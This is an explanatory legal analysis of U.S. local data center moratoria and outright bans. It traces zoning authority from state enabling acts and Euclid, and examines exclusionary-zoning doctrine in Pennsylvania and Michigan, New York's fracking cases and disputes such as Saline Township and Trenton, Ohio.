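# Local data center moratoria in the United States: their legal basis, their limits and the case against outright bans (2026)

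## How local governments control land use, and what a moratorium is

A data center moratorium is a temporary halt by a town, city or county on accepting, processing or approving applications to build data centers. Local governments in the United States began to adopt them in large numbers in 2025. In *Moratorium Nation*, Bommarito (2026) counted at least 222 local pauses on data centers, solar and wind farms, and battery storage in 30 states by April 2026. Most were on data centers, and of the 213 pauses with a known date, 130 were from the first four months of 2026. Some communities want to ban data centers permanently. Whether they can depends first on where a local government gets its power over land.

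A large data center is a campus of warehouse-like buildings full of computer servers that run day and night. Nichols (2025), in *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence*, an issue of the American Planning Association's zoning magazine, reported that utilities now receive requests to connect single campuses that would draw 300 to 1,000 megawatts, compared with 20 to 50 for older ones. A campus drawing 300 megawatts around the clock uses as much electricity in a year as about 250,000 homes. Many zoning codes were written before such buildings existed and don't mention them, so planners have often classed them as warehouses or light industry.

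### From the state's police power to the local ordinance

Land use control in the United States begins with the states. Each holds the police power, a general authority to protect public health, safety, morals and welfare. The federal government has no such general power. States usually leave decisions about particular lots to local governments. A state legislature passes a zoning enabling act, which gives local governments part of the police power and sets the terms for using it. The local council then adopts a zoning ordinance, which divides the territory into districts and sets the uses allowed in each. A moratorium, often adopted as an interim (temporary) zoning ordinance, relies on this chain of authority. Bommarito warns that if any link is missing, the moratorium is void regardless of its merits.

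Most enabling acts are based on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *A Standard State Zoning Enabling Act* (1926), which an advisory committee drafted under Secretary Herbert Hoover. Nineteen states had already used an earlier edition in whole or in part by 1925. The 1926 act's first section empowers the legislative bodies of "cities and incorporated villages" to "regulate and restrict" buildings and the use of land, but it does not give counties that power. The drafters thought the phrase about cities and villages would cover the normal situation and left each state to add other kinds of municipality as needed, which is one reason zoning power is still so uneven outside city limits.

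The U.S. Supreme Court upheld zoning as constitutional in the same year, in *Euclid v. Ambler Co* (1926). The village of Euclid, Ohio, next to Cleveland, had divided its land into six classes of use district, from single-family houses to heavy industry. Ambler Realty, which owned 68 acres there, asked the courts to throw out the whole ordinance. It alleged that the land would sell for about $10,000 an acre for industry and no more than $2,500 for housing. Justice George Sutherland, writing for the majority, rejected the challenge by reasoning from the old law of nuisance, under which a harmless activity can become a wrong because of where it happens. His example was a pig in the parlor instead of the barnyard.

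Courts still use the opinion's standard of review. If the validity of a zoning classification is "fairly debatable", judges must defer to the council that made it. Anyone challenging an ordinance under the Constitution must show that it is "clearly arbitrary and unreasonable", with no substantial relation to public health, safety, morals or general welfare, and few can do so. Bommarito argues that a moratorium with a legitimate planning purpose passes this test almost by definition, because pausing a kind of development is the sort of policy choice that courts leave to legislators.

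That is probably right, but the *Euclid* standard applies to whether a government used its power reasonably. A court has no reason to defer to a county that never had the power.

### City, county or township

States start from one of two opposite presumptions about local power. Under Dillon's Rule, named for the Iowa judge John Forrest Dillon, who set it out in 1868, a local government has only the powers that the state has expressly granted, those that the grants necessarily imply, and those essential to its declared purposes. Courts resolve any reasonable doubt against the local government, so a town that wants a moratorium needs to find a statute that permits one. The U.S. Supreme Court endorsed the same view of local government in *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), treating municipalities as creations of the state, which may change or withdraw their powers at will. Under home rule,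 a local government may act unless the state forbids it, so the town's lawyer checks instead whether any statute prevents a moratorium. The state legislature can still override a local rule later, which lawyers call preemption.

Bommarito counts about 31 states that apply some form of Dillon's Rule, but a single label for a state can mislead because many states give home rule to some classes of local government and not others. Michigan is usually listed as a home rule state, and its constitution gives cities and villages broad authority. Its townships have only the powers the legislature has granted them, so a township that wants a moratorium must find its authority in the state's zoning act and obey that act's limits. Ohio's constitution gives home rule to municipalities but not to counties or townships.

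Texas shows what can happen when a county, rather than a city, adopts a moratorium. Texas cities can zone, but counties typically cannot block development. Yet Goldenstein (2026), reporting for *The Texas Tribune*, found that almost half of the state's planned data centers are to be built in unincorporated areas, which lie outside any city, compared with 12 percent of existing ones. In May 2026 Hill County, a rural county in North Texas, adopted a pause of up to one year, apparently the first in the state. A developer, RCM Hill, sued for $100 million, arguing that the county had "exceeded its lawful powers". In early June the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the pause and adopted a checklist for developers instead.

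Hill County's judge, who presides over the commissioners, had called the proposed moratorium "illegal" at the May 12 meeting, and one commissioner had said it was "against the law", according to the complaint as recounted in KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). The developer later dropped its suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale's client alert *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. The suit therefore set no precedent, but commissioners in Hood County, also in Texas, twice declined to impose a pause after hearing doubts about their authority, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026). A Texas city would have had much stronger legal authority to adopt the same text.

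### The three elements of a moratorium

Bommarito defines a moratorium as a temporary measure that accompanies an active planning process and addresses a problem the government has identified. A measure that lacks any of these features is instead a permanent ban, an arbitrary freeze or an indefinite delay. *Land Use Moratoria* (2010), the New York Department of State's guide for local governments, gives a similar description. It describes a local enactment that suspends a landowner's right to obtain approvals while the community considers changing its plan or land use rules to deal with circumstances that the current rules do not address.

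In a typical example, commissioners in DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day pause in the summer of 2025 after a developer proposed a data center campus on about 95 acres. They cited emissions from diesel generators, water demand, stormwater, noise and possible increases in electricity rates. According to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*, the resolution stopped the county from accepting, granting or denying applications for nearly everything a data center would need, including rezonings, building permits and business licenses. Data centers already operating lawfully could continue.

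Many moratoria do not include every part of this definition in their text. Only 39.8 percent of the ordinances that Bommarito examined documented a gap in the existing rules as the reason for acting, and about one in five contained the detailed findings that courts expect. More of them, 64.3 percent, included an explicit statement that the government meant to study the matter. The rest, more than a third, do not state the intent to study that is supposed to distinguish a moratorium from a plain refusal, although a council may study the matter without announcing it.

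### Bans, conditional uses and quiet refusals

An outright ban is a permanent rule that prohibits a use everywhere in the municipality. A moratorium also blocks permits, but only temporarily. Perkins Coie calls moratoria regulatory "time-outs". When the period ends, the government has to apply its old rules or new ones, and developers can submit their applications again. To enact a ban, a council has to amend the zoning ordinance through the full legislative process.

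A change from by-right to conditional use is easier to confuse with a moratorium, because local governments often choose between the two in response to the same pressure. Officials must approve a by-right use if the project meets the written standards, and there is no public hearing. Nichols points out that a campus drawing 100 megawatts or more can get its permit this way, on the same terms as a warehouse, and that the neighbors may hear of it only when construction starts. A conditional use needs case-by-case approval, usually after a hearing. Codes also use the terms "special use permit" and "special exception". Some codes distinguish among these terms, but all of these permits allow a board or council to use its judgment.

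Harrisonburg, Virginia, ended by-right approval for data centers in its industrial zones, according to the National League of Cities' *Community Strategies to Address Data Center Development and Operation* (2025). Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, had publicly concluded that it could not lawfully impose a blanket moratorium, so it also ended by-right approval. Unlike a moratorium, the new rule is permanent and lets developers keep applying, but a project that meets the standards is no longer assured of a permit.

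A local government can also halt development without announcing it, when staff stop returning calls, leave applications unprocessed and repeatedly postpone hearings. Lawyers call this a de facto moratorium, and it is the hardest kind to defend because no council has voted for the delay or given reasons for it. An older edition of the New York guide, the New York Department of State's *Land Use Moratoria* (1999), notes that courts have had little patience with delay imposed by administrative officials alone, and have held it improper where there was no legislative support and no immediate danger to health or safety. Under the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statutes*, a local government that engages in a pattern of delaying or stopping permits must adopt either a formal moratorium, with the required findings and hearing, or a strategy for its overstretched public facilities.

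### Where the definitions strain

Courts may consider the combined length of a moratorium's renewals, even if each renewal is temporary. From 1968 onwards, the town of Gardiner, New York, renewed a one-year moratorium every year, barring almost everything except housing while it slowly worked towards a zoning ordinance. In *Lake Illyria Corporation v. Town of Gardiner* (1974), a state appeals court added the renewals together, found a four-year delay with little planning during most of it, and struck the measure down. A later New York case suggests that steady planning would not have saved the measure. In 1985 an appeals court held that a moratorium of more than five years in the town of Stanford had gone on too long, even though the town had adopted a master plan and completed a draft zoning ordinance during that time. Planning and a short duration are therefore separate requirements, at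 least in New York.

DeKalb County has extended its 100-day pause on data centers several times. Cuddy & Feder, a New York law firm that is openly critical of the state's local pauses, counted at least 20 active ones there in the summer of 2026, some lasting three years, and accused municipalities of using them as "indefinite bans". That accusation is too broad to accept for all 20 without checking what each town did during its pause. Consultants' reports, draft ordinances and hearing dates can show whether a renewed measure is still a moratorium or has become a ban, whatever its title.

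A zoning code that never names data centers can also prohibit them, perhaps without anyone having intended it. Pasadena, California, has no data center use in its code, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Data Centers and Land Use*, another law firm alert. The firm expects the city to decide applications individually, but adds that codes of this type generally disallow any use they do not list. When a code doesn't mention data centers, a planner in one town may treat them as warehouses and have to approve them by right, while a planner in another may find no matching use and have to reject them.

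The second town has no moratorium, because its rule has no end date, no accompanying study and no stated problem. Officials are applying the code as written, not quietly stalling projects. If the code leaves no place in the town for data centers, the rule fits the definition of an outright ban, even if the council never considered data centers. In Michigan, a developer and a group of landowners sued a township that had refused to rezone about 575 acres of farmland, alleging that its ordinance left no location where a data center could go. In a town with such a code, a moratorium has less effect than it seems to, because data centers were already prohibited. It mainly stops people from requesting a rezoning or a change to the code.

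### From pausing to prohibiting

In a 2026 guide, the advocacy group Local Progress advises local officials to skip the moratorium and seek an outright prohibition wherever they have the legal authority and political support (Local Progress, 2026).

The founding documents of American zoning do not settle whether a municipality may ban a lawful use everywhere within its borders. The Standard Act says in a note that adding the word "exclude" to "regulate and restrict" would gain nothing, because the phrase was already broad enough. It does not explain whether this meant exclusion from a district or from an entire city. Euclid's ordinance included a class of uses that were "prohibited altogether", but Ambler's case did not depend on that class and the Supreme Court did not rule on it. Justice Sutherland stressed that the village had confined industry to certain areas rather than barred it entirely.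 He also left room for cases in which the general public interest would so far outweigh the municipality's that the municipality could not stand in the way. Courts in some states have since developed a doctrine against excluding a lawful use from a whole municipality.

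## The argument that a total ban illegally excludes a lawful use

By August 2026, more than 25 New Jersey municipalities had banned data centers (Hayes, 2026, *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*). Lawyers doubt that such bans would survive in states that protect lawful uses from exclusion. They argue that a data center is a lawful use of land, that state law forbids a municipality to exclude a lawful use from its whole territory, and that an outright ban does so without sufficient justification.

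Lawyers on both sides of these disputes accept at least part of this argument. Napoli Shkolnik's *Data Center Bans & Moratoriums*, a law firm's overview of the litigation, cites municipal attorneys for the view that local governments generally cannot prohibit an otherwise lawful business. Plunkett Cooney's *Community Protection for Data Center Siting and Permitting*, a page advertising the firm's services to municipalities, lists "exclusionary zoning risks" among the problems it helps them with. The most detailed version is in *Data Centers and Gas-Fired Power Plants* (February 2026), by Brigitte Meyer and Donna Kohut of PennFuture, an environmental group that objects to the gas-fired power plants built alongside data centers. Meyer and Kohut tell Pennsylvania municipalities that they cannot ban data centers or "zone out" the use. PennFuture would presumably have preferred a different answer,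 so its advice carries more weight than the same advice from a developer's lawyer.

A town would struggle to deny that a data center is a lawful use. Pennsylvania courts have treated quarries, billboards and landfills as legitimate businesses, and a use does not lose that status just because neighbors dislike it. The town has a stronger argument if it concedes that data centers in general are lawful but claims that a "hyperscale" campus, the very large kind built for cloud and AI companies, is a separate use.

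Only some states forbid local governments from excluding a lawful use. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, tells residents in *Bans and Moratoriums* that towns, cities and counties can ban the construction of new data centers. That is too broad for Pennsylvania and Michigan, which have the most explicit rules against exclusion, but it may be right in states without such a rule.

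### Pennsylvania's constitutional rule

In most zoning disputes, a court asks only whether the council's choice was fairly debatable. Pennsylvania's courts examine a total ban more closely because the usual defense of zoning, that it sorts activities by place, does not apply. Under ordinary zoning, a landowner who cannot open a factory in one district can open it in another, but a total ban leaves no district where the use is allowed. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Exton Quarries* (1967), when it struck down a township's ban on quarrying.

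The Pennsylvania Supreme Court extended its rule against total bans to apartments in *Girsh Appeal* (1970). It noted that it had already rejected total bans on quarries, flashing signs and billboards, and held that a township could not have a zoning scheme with "no reasonable provision for apartment uses". That wording also covers a code that never mentions a use, so a Pennsylvania township whose old code doesn't mention data centers may already be breaking the rule.

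The rule rests on property rights. In Justice Wecht's 2022 opinion in *In re Charlestown Outdoor*, the state supreme court traced those rights to Article I, Section 1 of the Pennsylvania Constitution, which protects the enjoyment of private property, and to the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the U.S. Constitution. The legislature can change how courts hear exclusion claims, but it cannot repeal the constitutional protection by statute.

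Courts presume that an ordinance is valid, so the developer must first prove that the municipality excludes the use. If the developer succeeds, the municipality must prove that the exclusion bears a substantial relationship to public health, safety, morality or welfare. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of a case from Lower Providence Township, outside Philadelphia, the court found the township's total ban on sanitary landfills unconstitutional because the township had not proved this. The ban failed even though few uses are less welcome than a landfill. A township that wants to ban data centers would have to show more than Lower Providence did.

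A township defending a total ban would have some evidence to offer. Plunkett Cooney estimates that cooling a 100-megawatt data center takes about 530,000 gallons of water a day. Meyer and Kohut note that Pennsylvania's environment department does not limit how much water an owner draws from a private well. A township that depends on one small aquifer might convince a judge that no site within its borders is safe. Most townships would find this harder, because water use varies widely with the cooling system and can be as low as a small office building's. A judge would want to know why a limit on withdrawals, or on noise, would not solve the problem.

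Electricity bills are a weaker justification for a ban, although they are among Pennsylvanians' main worries about data centers. Municipalities there cannot regulate electricity prices or decide when and where a customer connects to the grid, so a township that cited bills would be defending its ban with a harm that the state has put outside its control. Meyer and Kohut conclude that total prohibitions of a legitimate use are "almost always" unconstitutional in Pennsylvania. A ban might therefore survive in an exceptional township, but townships in general cannot rely on one.

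### When a use is legal on paper but impossible to build

An ordinance excludes a use *de jure* when it bars the use everywhere. It excludes a use *de facto* when it appears to permit the use but sets conditions that nobody can meet. According to ArentFox Schiff, a data center developer in Pennsylvania has claimed de facto exclusion, arguing that a township's limits on height and noise made construction impractical.

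Showing that an ordinance makes a use impractical may not be enough to prove exclusion. In *Habit OPCO v. Borough of Dunmore* (2011), a Pennsylvania appeals court found de facto exclusion where the borough's setbacks, the minimum distances between a building and its surroundings, left no plot large enough for the use. The decision is unreported, so it carries less weight than a published one, but it shows what a developer should try to prove.

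A township might allow data centers in one industrial zone but require them to stand 1,500 feet from any home, the distance used in Jonesborough, Tennessee, according to Napoli Shkolnik. A single house would then rule out a circle of about 160 acres, and a few farmhouses along the edge of the zone could rule out all of it. If the township measured the 1,500 feet from every lot line, a square lot would need more than 206 acres before it had room for any building. The developer's engineer would draw these distances on the zoning map. If no buildable land remained, the township would have excluded data centers while appearing to permit them, though even one expensive and awkward parcel would give it a respectable defense.

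The *Charlestown* case limits the doctrine, which could matter a great deal for data centers. Charlestown Township, in Chester County, allowed billboards in only one district, beside the Pennsylvania Turnpike. In 2011 the state transportation department built an interchange there. Its regulations prohibit billboards within 500 feet of an interchange, which effectively closed the whole district to them. A billboard company argued that the township now had to allow billboards elsewhere. The state supreme court disagreed because the state regulation, not the zoning ordinance, excluded them.

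Data centers also depend on things a township does not control, above all electricity, so developers look for sites near high-voltage lines. A township that allowed data centers in a district miles from the nearest such line could argue, as Charlestown did, that somebody else's decision was keeping them out. But Charlestown's district was suitable when the township created it in 2004, and the interchange came later. A township that chose a district without adequate power in 2026 would have known, or could easily have found out, that nobody would build there, and a court could reasonably treat the exclusion as the township's own doing.

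Pennsylvania appeals courts have refused to find exclusion where land was available for a use when the township zoned the district, but owners later used that land for something else. So a township that opens a half-empty industrial park to data centers does not have to rezone when warehouses take the last lots. Its defense is weaker if the park was already full when it allowed data centers there. The *PEII Data Center Model Ordinance* (2026), a template from the PA Chamber, the state's main business lobby, also treats too little industrial land as an exclusion concern.

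### What a successful challenger wins

When a Pennsylvania developer wins a challenge to a ban, the state's planning code lets the court approve the proposed development, in whole or in part, so the developer may not have to wait for a new ordinance. Meyer and Kohut say that the challenger can generally build the excluded use on its chosen site, even if the land is zoned residential. *Proactive Zoning in Pennsylvania*, a guide from the law firm Houston Harbaugh, says only that the challenger "could potentially" develop the use. The difference matters to a developer with a poor site, but under either version, a township that bans data centers everywhere may lose the power to keep one away from houses.

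Developers often file the challenge together with a proposed amendment that would fix the defect, called a landowner's curative amendment. In *H.R. Miller Co. v. Board of Supervisors* (1992), a quarry company claimed that Lancaster Township had excluded quarrying and proposed a "Mineral Recovery District" that included the company's own land. A data center developer could likewise propose a district that includes its own site.

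A township can avoid this by first formally declaring all or part of its own zoning ordinance invalid under the municipal curative amendment procedure. Within 30 days of the declaration, it must pass a resolution setting out the defects. It has 180 days from the declaration to adopt a correction or reaffirm the old ordinance, and during that period landowners cannot force it to consider their own amendments on the same grounds.

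Montgomery Township, near Philadelphia, used this procedure in March 2026. Its code neither defined nor permitted data centers. According to North Penn Now, the supervisors acknowledged in their resolution that the ordinance could be exclusionary and warned that developers might otherwise win court approval for projects without any local standards. Pennsylvania municipalities cannot adopt an ordinary moratorium, but the procedure gives them some of what one would provide.

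But the township must start the procedure before anybody files a validity challenge, and it normally cannot use it again for the same defect within 36 months. East Whiteland Township, in Chester County, began revising its data center rules this way in spring 2026, when a 1.6-million-square-foot project was already before its supervisors. MONTCO Today's *East Whiteland Revising Data Center Zoning Ordinance Following Opposition* (2026) reported that the revision would not affect that project. In a statement published by Pennsylvania House Democrats, a state legislator named Friel complained of a "race to file" among data center developers and called the existing procedure insufficient. His complaint is fair for small townships with part-time officials, because they have to make their declaration in public after a developer may have spent months preparing its challenge in private.

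### Michigan's test of demonstrated need

Under Section 207 of the *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006), codified as MCL 125.3207, neither a zoning ordinance nor a "zoning decision" may "have the effect of totally prohibiting" a use throughout a locality where there is "a demonstrated need for that land use". This rule does not apply if the locality has no place "where the use may be appropriately located", or if the use is unlawful.

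The words "have the effect of" cover de facto exclusion, so a township cannot comply by permitting data centers under impossible conditions. The words "zoning decision" mean that a developer can challenge a single vote, such as a refusal to rezone, as well as the text of the ordinance. The word "totally" helps the local government, because a rule that leaves data centers one realistic location does not prohibit them totally, even if it rules out the developer's preferred land.

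Michigan's "demonstrated need" requirement is the largest difference from Pennsylvania, where a developer does not have to show that anyone needs the excluded use. A developer in Michigan has to prove a need that exists "within either that local unit of government or the surrounding area within the state". The statute does not define need or the extent of the surrounding area. The Michigan Legislature's *Township Zoning Act* (1943) contained an almost identical section for townships from 1979 until the 2006 act replaced it.

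A developer would first point to demand, citing customers willing to spend billions of dollars and long queues of data centers waiting for power from utilities. A township can answer that this shows only that somebody wants to build. If demand were enough, the word "need" would add nothing to the statute, because any business that sues for permission to build expects paying customers. The Michigan Supreme Court took that view in a 2001 case about billboards in the city of Holland.

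The township can also argue that the need for a data center isn't local. Gravel is heavy and expensive to haul, so a quarry mostly serves nearby builders and a county's gravel shortage is a local need, whereas a data center in rural Michigan can serve customers in Texas or Germany. The developer might show that local hospitals, universities and businesses need computing close by, but that would better justify a modest facility than a campus designed to train AI models. The lack of local need is probably a Michigan township's best argument, though no court appears to have ruled on it for a hyperscale data center.

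A township might also argue that it has no appropriate location for a data center. A small, built-up suburb could argue this convincingly, but a rural township with hundreds of acres of open land next to a transmission line would struggle, because the developer would point to its own site. Michigan courts have generally expected the challenger to show that a suitable location exists, so a developer with a weak site plan could lose on this point even where the need is clear.

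### Saline Township

The most prominent data center test of this rule was a Michigan lawsuit over 575 acres of farmland in Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,300 people near Ann Arbor. On September 10, 2025, the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the land for a project by the developer Related Digital. Related Digital's affiliate and the landowners sued two days later. They alleged exclusionary zoning barred by the Michigan Constitution, which they described as a community unreasonably excluding a legitimate land use, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The Saline Post's *Related Digital, Landowners Sue Saline Township for Rezoning Denial* reported that they asked the court to declare the refusal unlawful and issue an injunction allowing the project.

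The township's lawyers described the risks of fighting the lawsuit. Fred Lucas, the township attorney, told residents that the plaintiffs might add a claim for money damages. According to Planet Detroit, he said another Michigan township had recently been ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, an outcome he called "rare, but it's not impossible". David Landry, who also represented the township, said the plaintiffs had evidence of a legitimate, legal use and of a demonstrated need. The Sun Times News reported that he thought it reasonable to assume the surrounding area could include all of Washtenaw County.

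The board soon voted to settle, with only the supervisor, Jim Marion, opposed. The consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order, allowed the data center to go ahead. Planet Detroit listed $8 million for area fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community investment fund, along with water protections and a fund for dismantling the facility. Those three payments total about 0.2 percent of the project's reported $7 billion cost. The land restrictions may be worth more to the township. The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response* described terms that limited the property to a data center and agriculture and barred expansion.

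After the settlement, the board rezoned the land from agricultural to industrial on January 14, 2026, "as ordered by" the circuit court. It reversed the rezoning later that month, and Landry explained that a court "cannot order a municipal entity to zone any particular way". ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported that the project could still continue under the consent judgment. Because the rezoning had been reversed, residents who had hoped to put it to a referendum could no longer do so.

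One resident, Haushalter, tried to join the case to ask the court to set the settlement aside. She argued in her filings that the board had broken the state's Open Meetings Act by not voting in public on the final terms, according to The Sun Times News (2026). The court refused to let her join. By the time of the hearing, the developers had paid the utility DTE Energy a nonrefundable $40 million deposit, and $2 billion of specialized equipment was on order, Planet Detroit reported.

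Lawyers often cite Saline Township first when discussing exclusionary zoning and data centers, but no judge ruled on the exclusion claim. The plaintiffs never had to prove need at trial, and the township never had to explain why its farmland was inappropriate. Landry's assessment of the evidence also came from a lawyer explaining the lawsuit to an angry community that could not easily afford to lose it. The case does show that a township of 2,300 residents may be unwilling to test a plausible claim in court when the plaintiff has a $7 billion project at stake.

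### A town whose neighbor already has data centers

In Pennsylvania, each municipality has to provide for every lawful use itself. It normally cannot defend a ban by arguing, as residents often do, that the next town already hosts several data centers and that the region has done its part. Franklin County's *Data Center Ordinance* page says the requirement applies even where the use does not suit the municipality's pattern of development.

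Joint planning creates an exception. If several municipalities have adopted a comprehensive plan together, and each has a zoning ordinance generally consistent with it, whoever hears the exclusion claim must consider whether the use is available under the other members' ordinances "within a reasonable geographic area". Municipalities can also adopt a single joint zoning ordinance, which must allow the use somewhere in their combined territory. Six townships could then allow data centers in an industrial corridor in one township and exclude them from the other five.

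Charlestown had joined such a plan with five neighbors in 2008. Its zoning hearing board ruled that the plan defeated the billboard company's claim, because several of the neighbors permitted billboards. The state supreme court decided the case on the other ground and left that ruling alone. The statute refers to the availability of uses under the neighbors' zoning, not to buildings that already exist, so a neighbor that hosts three data centers but has since prohibited any more would be of little help to a township.

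Michigan's statute makes data centers in neighboring communities relevant even without a joint plan, but the evidence could help either side. The township can argue that nearby data centers already meet the need, and the developer can respond that the need continues because they are full and companies keep trying to build more. Since the developer has to demonstrate need, vague references to the growth of AI should not be enough. Vacancy figures, waiting lists and testimony from local customers would be much better evidence.

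### A ban only on large data centers

In November 2026 voters in Trenton, Ohio, amended their city charter to prohibit data centers that need more than 25 megawatts of power. About 80 percent voted in favor, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). Montgomery County, Maryland, used the same threshold for its 18-month pause on large data centers, described in *Local Governments Push Back Against Data Center Development* (Modrich, 2026). Groton, Connecticut, banned data centers larger than 12,500 square feet, according to AI Now Institute's *Prohibit or Restrict Data Center Development*. The campus planned in Trenton would cover nearly a million square feet, about 80 times Groton's limit.

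Smaller data centers remain legal under all of these rules, so a town has banned a use completely only if hyperscale data centers count as a separate use. Otherwise, it has only regulated the size of data centers. Neither Pennsylvania's constitutional rule nor Michigan's statute settles how narrowly a court should define a use.

In Pennsylvania, a developer would rely on *Township of Exeter v. Zoning Hearing Board* (2009). Exeter had limited signs to 25 square feet, while standard billboards measure hundreds of square feet. The state supreme court accepted that the limit was a de facto exclusion of billboards, even though it allowed tiny ones. A 25-megawatt limit on data centers looks similar when compared with new campuses that need more than ten times as much power.

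The township can also cite a 1983 Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision. A landowner argued that Wrightstown Township had illegally excluded townhouses as a distinct use, although its code had a zone for multifamily housing. The court sided with Wrightstown. A municipality does not necessarily have to provide for every variety of a use once it has provided for the use in some reasonable form.

The two decisions can be reconciled by comparing what each rule still allowed. Exeter's allowed no billboard that the industry would ordinarily build, while Wrightstown's left room for other multifamily housing. A township with a 25-megawatt limit should therefore collect examples of data centers that companies have recently built below it. Some older campuses drew less than that, so such examples should exist, and the limit has a fair chance of surviving in Pennsylvania. Groton's 12,500-square-foot limit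 would be harder to defend there because it may leave room for little more than a company's own server room.

Towns can weaken this defense by defining large and small data centers separately in their ordinances. Residents say, with good reason, that a hyperscale campus has almost nothing in common with the server building behind a hospital. Meyer and Kohut suggest that municipalities consider defining a "data center campus" separately, which is sensible for a township that intends to permit both kinds somewhere. But if a township permits only the small kind, the developer can cite the two definitions as evidence that they are different uses. The landowner in Wrightstown based its case on the code's separate definitions of townhouses and multifamily dwellings. A township that wants a size limit would do better to define data centers once and apply the same limit on power or floor area to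 every one.

In Michigan, a developer who persuades the court that a hyperscale campus is its own land use will find it easier to show a total prohibition. But the statute requires a demonstrated need for "that land use", so the developer must also show that the area needs a hyperscale campus in particular. Evidence that local hospitals need computing capacity would no longer be enough. This makes a size limit safer in Michigan than in Pennsylvania, at least where smaller data centers can realistically be built.

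Neither state's rule applies in Trenton. Prologis, the developer of a 250-megawatt project there, sued the city in federal court on November 12, nine days after the vote. The company calls the charter amendment unconstitutional, but its argument, as Giella describes it, depends mainly on the permits it already had and the money it had spent. A judge could let Prologis finish its buildings for those reasons without deciding whether a city may prohibit future projects of that size.

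## Where a town may be able to ban data centers outright

A business that is legal under state law does not automatically have a right to operate in every town, and in many states neither the courts nor the legislature has created one. Some states, such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, explicitly limit total bans. Elsewhere, a developer challenging a ban usually has to prove that it is arbitrary under the deferential *Euclid* standard.

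Supporters of bans can also answer the Pennsylvania courts' objection that a total ban leaves a use with no place to go. They can argue that land uses should be sorted across a region rather than within each town. A region can sensibly put its data centers in an industrial port and keep them out of a farming township 30 miles away. The landowner in the farming township can still use the land for everything else the code permits. If towns together shut out something the state needs, the legislature can overrule all of them with one statute, and supporters would rather leave that choice to legislators than to judges. Their argument is weaker where all the neighboring towns have banned data centers too, because the region then has no place for them.

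### Wisconsin

*Municipal Regulation of Data Centers* (2026), an article in the Wisconsin law firm Boardman Clark's newsletter for local governments, contains the plainest advice in favor of bans. The firm tells local governments that current state law allows them to use zoning to prohibit data centers outright. It cites no court decision for this and gives the point one sentence in an article mostly about milder tools, so the advice is an informed opinion on a question that nobody seems to have tested in court. Future legislation could also limit local bans. Wisconsin legislators introduced several data center bills in their last session, although none had passed when the firm wrote.

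A town needs its own zoning to ban data centers, and some Wisconsin towns leave zoning to the county or have none. Such a town can still require data centers to have a license under its general police power, but Boardman Clark warns that a licensing rule cannot prohibit them outright, because a court might then treat it as a zoning ordinance. The firm suggests as a model the mine licensing rule in *Zwiefelhofer v. Town of Cooks Valley*, which the court did not treat as a zoning ordinance even though it restricted mining throughout the town. Citing what it calls anecdotal evidence, the firm also says developers seem to find unzoned towns near high-voltage lines especially attractive. If that is right, the towns most likely to receive a proposal often lack the zoning power needed to ban it.

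Any zoning change must also conform to the town's comprehensive plan, the long-term document that guides its land use rules. Amending the plan requires a resolution from the plan commission and a public hearing announced at least 30 days ahead. A ban cannot close a data center that already operates lawfully. When the firm wrote, most of the Wisconsin municipalities that had acted had chosen a temporary moratorium instead of a ban.

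### New York's mining and fracking cases

New York has firmer authority for bans because its highest court, the Court of Appeals, has twice upheld a town's decision to ban a whole industry. In *Gernatt Asphalt Products v. Town of Sardinia* (1996), the town had removed mining from the permitted uses in every district. A mining company argued that a town could restrict mining to certain districts but could not ban it from all of them. The court held that a town with minerals need not allow mining anywhere within its borders, provided that limiting it is a reasonable use of the police power.

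The court relied on that decision in 2014, when it ruled on gas drilling bans that two rural towns had adopted in 2011. Norse Energy had been acquiring gas leases in Dryden since 2006. In August 2011, after a public hearing and a review of scientific studies, Dryden's board voted unanimously to prohibit all oil and gas exploration, extraction and storage. Middlefield, whose main industries are farming and tourism, commissioned a study of hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, and then adopted a similar ban. Norse and a company with leases in Middlefield sued. They argued that the bans were invalid because New York's oil and gas law supersedes local laws "relating to the regulation of" those industries.

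The companies lost in *Matter of Wallach v Town of Dryden*. Graffeo wrote for the majority that courts will strike down a zoning law on this ground only if the legislature clearly expressed an intent to take the decision away from towns. The oil and gas law's wording closely resembled that of a mining statute, which the court had held in 1987 displaced local rules about how a mine operates but not zoning rules about where mining may take place. Graffeo also noted that, unlike state laws on hazardous waste facilities and casinos, the oil and gas law did not expressly mention local zoning, and nothing in its history suggested that legislators had considered it.

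The companies also argued that a total ban amounts to regulating the industry, even if a town may keep drilling out of some districts. This is closer to the argument that data center developers make. The majority answered that *Gernatt* had already settled the point. Judge Pigott accepted the companies' argument in dissent, writing that the two towns had imposed a blanket ban on an industry "under the pretext of zoning". He objected to how detailed their ordinances were, but had less trouble with Sardinia's, which had simply removed mining as a permitted use. A New York town that wants to ban data centers would do well to follow Sardinia and keep its ordinance short.

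Sterk (2014), in *Municipalities Have Power to Zone Out Fracking*, thought the decision had implications well beyond gas, because it suggests that New York's legislature must use explicit language to override local zoning. If so, a developer arguing that state law overrides a town's data center ban would have to find a statute that plainly takes siting decisions away from towns.

### Would the reasoning carry over to data centers?

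Most of the court's reasoning about drilling bans would also apply to data centers, because it started from New York's home rule provision and general zoning statutes, which cover data centers as much as gas wells. A ban on data centers may even be easier to defend, since a company that one town turns away can build much the same data center in another. Gas and gravel can only be extracted where they lie, so a town that forbids extraction leaves them unused.

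State regulation could complicate this. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on new large data centers while state agencies draft comprehensive rules, Hayes reported. If the legislature later backs those rules with a clause like the one in the oil and gas law, a town's limits on a data center's noise or cooling system would be at risk because they govern how it operates. A flat ban, though stricter, would probably survive because it governs where data centers can be built.

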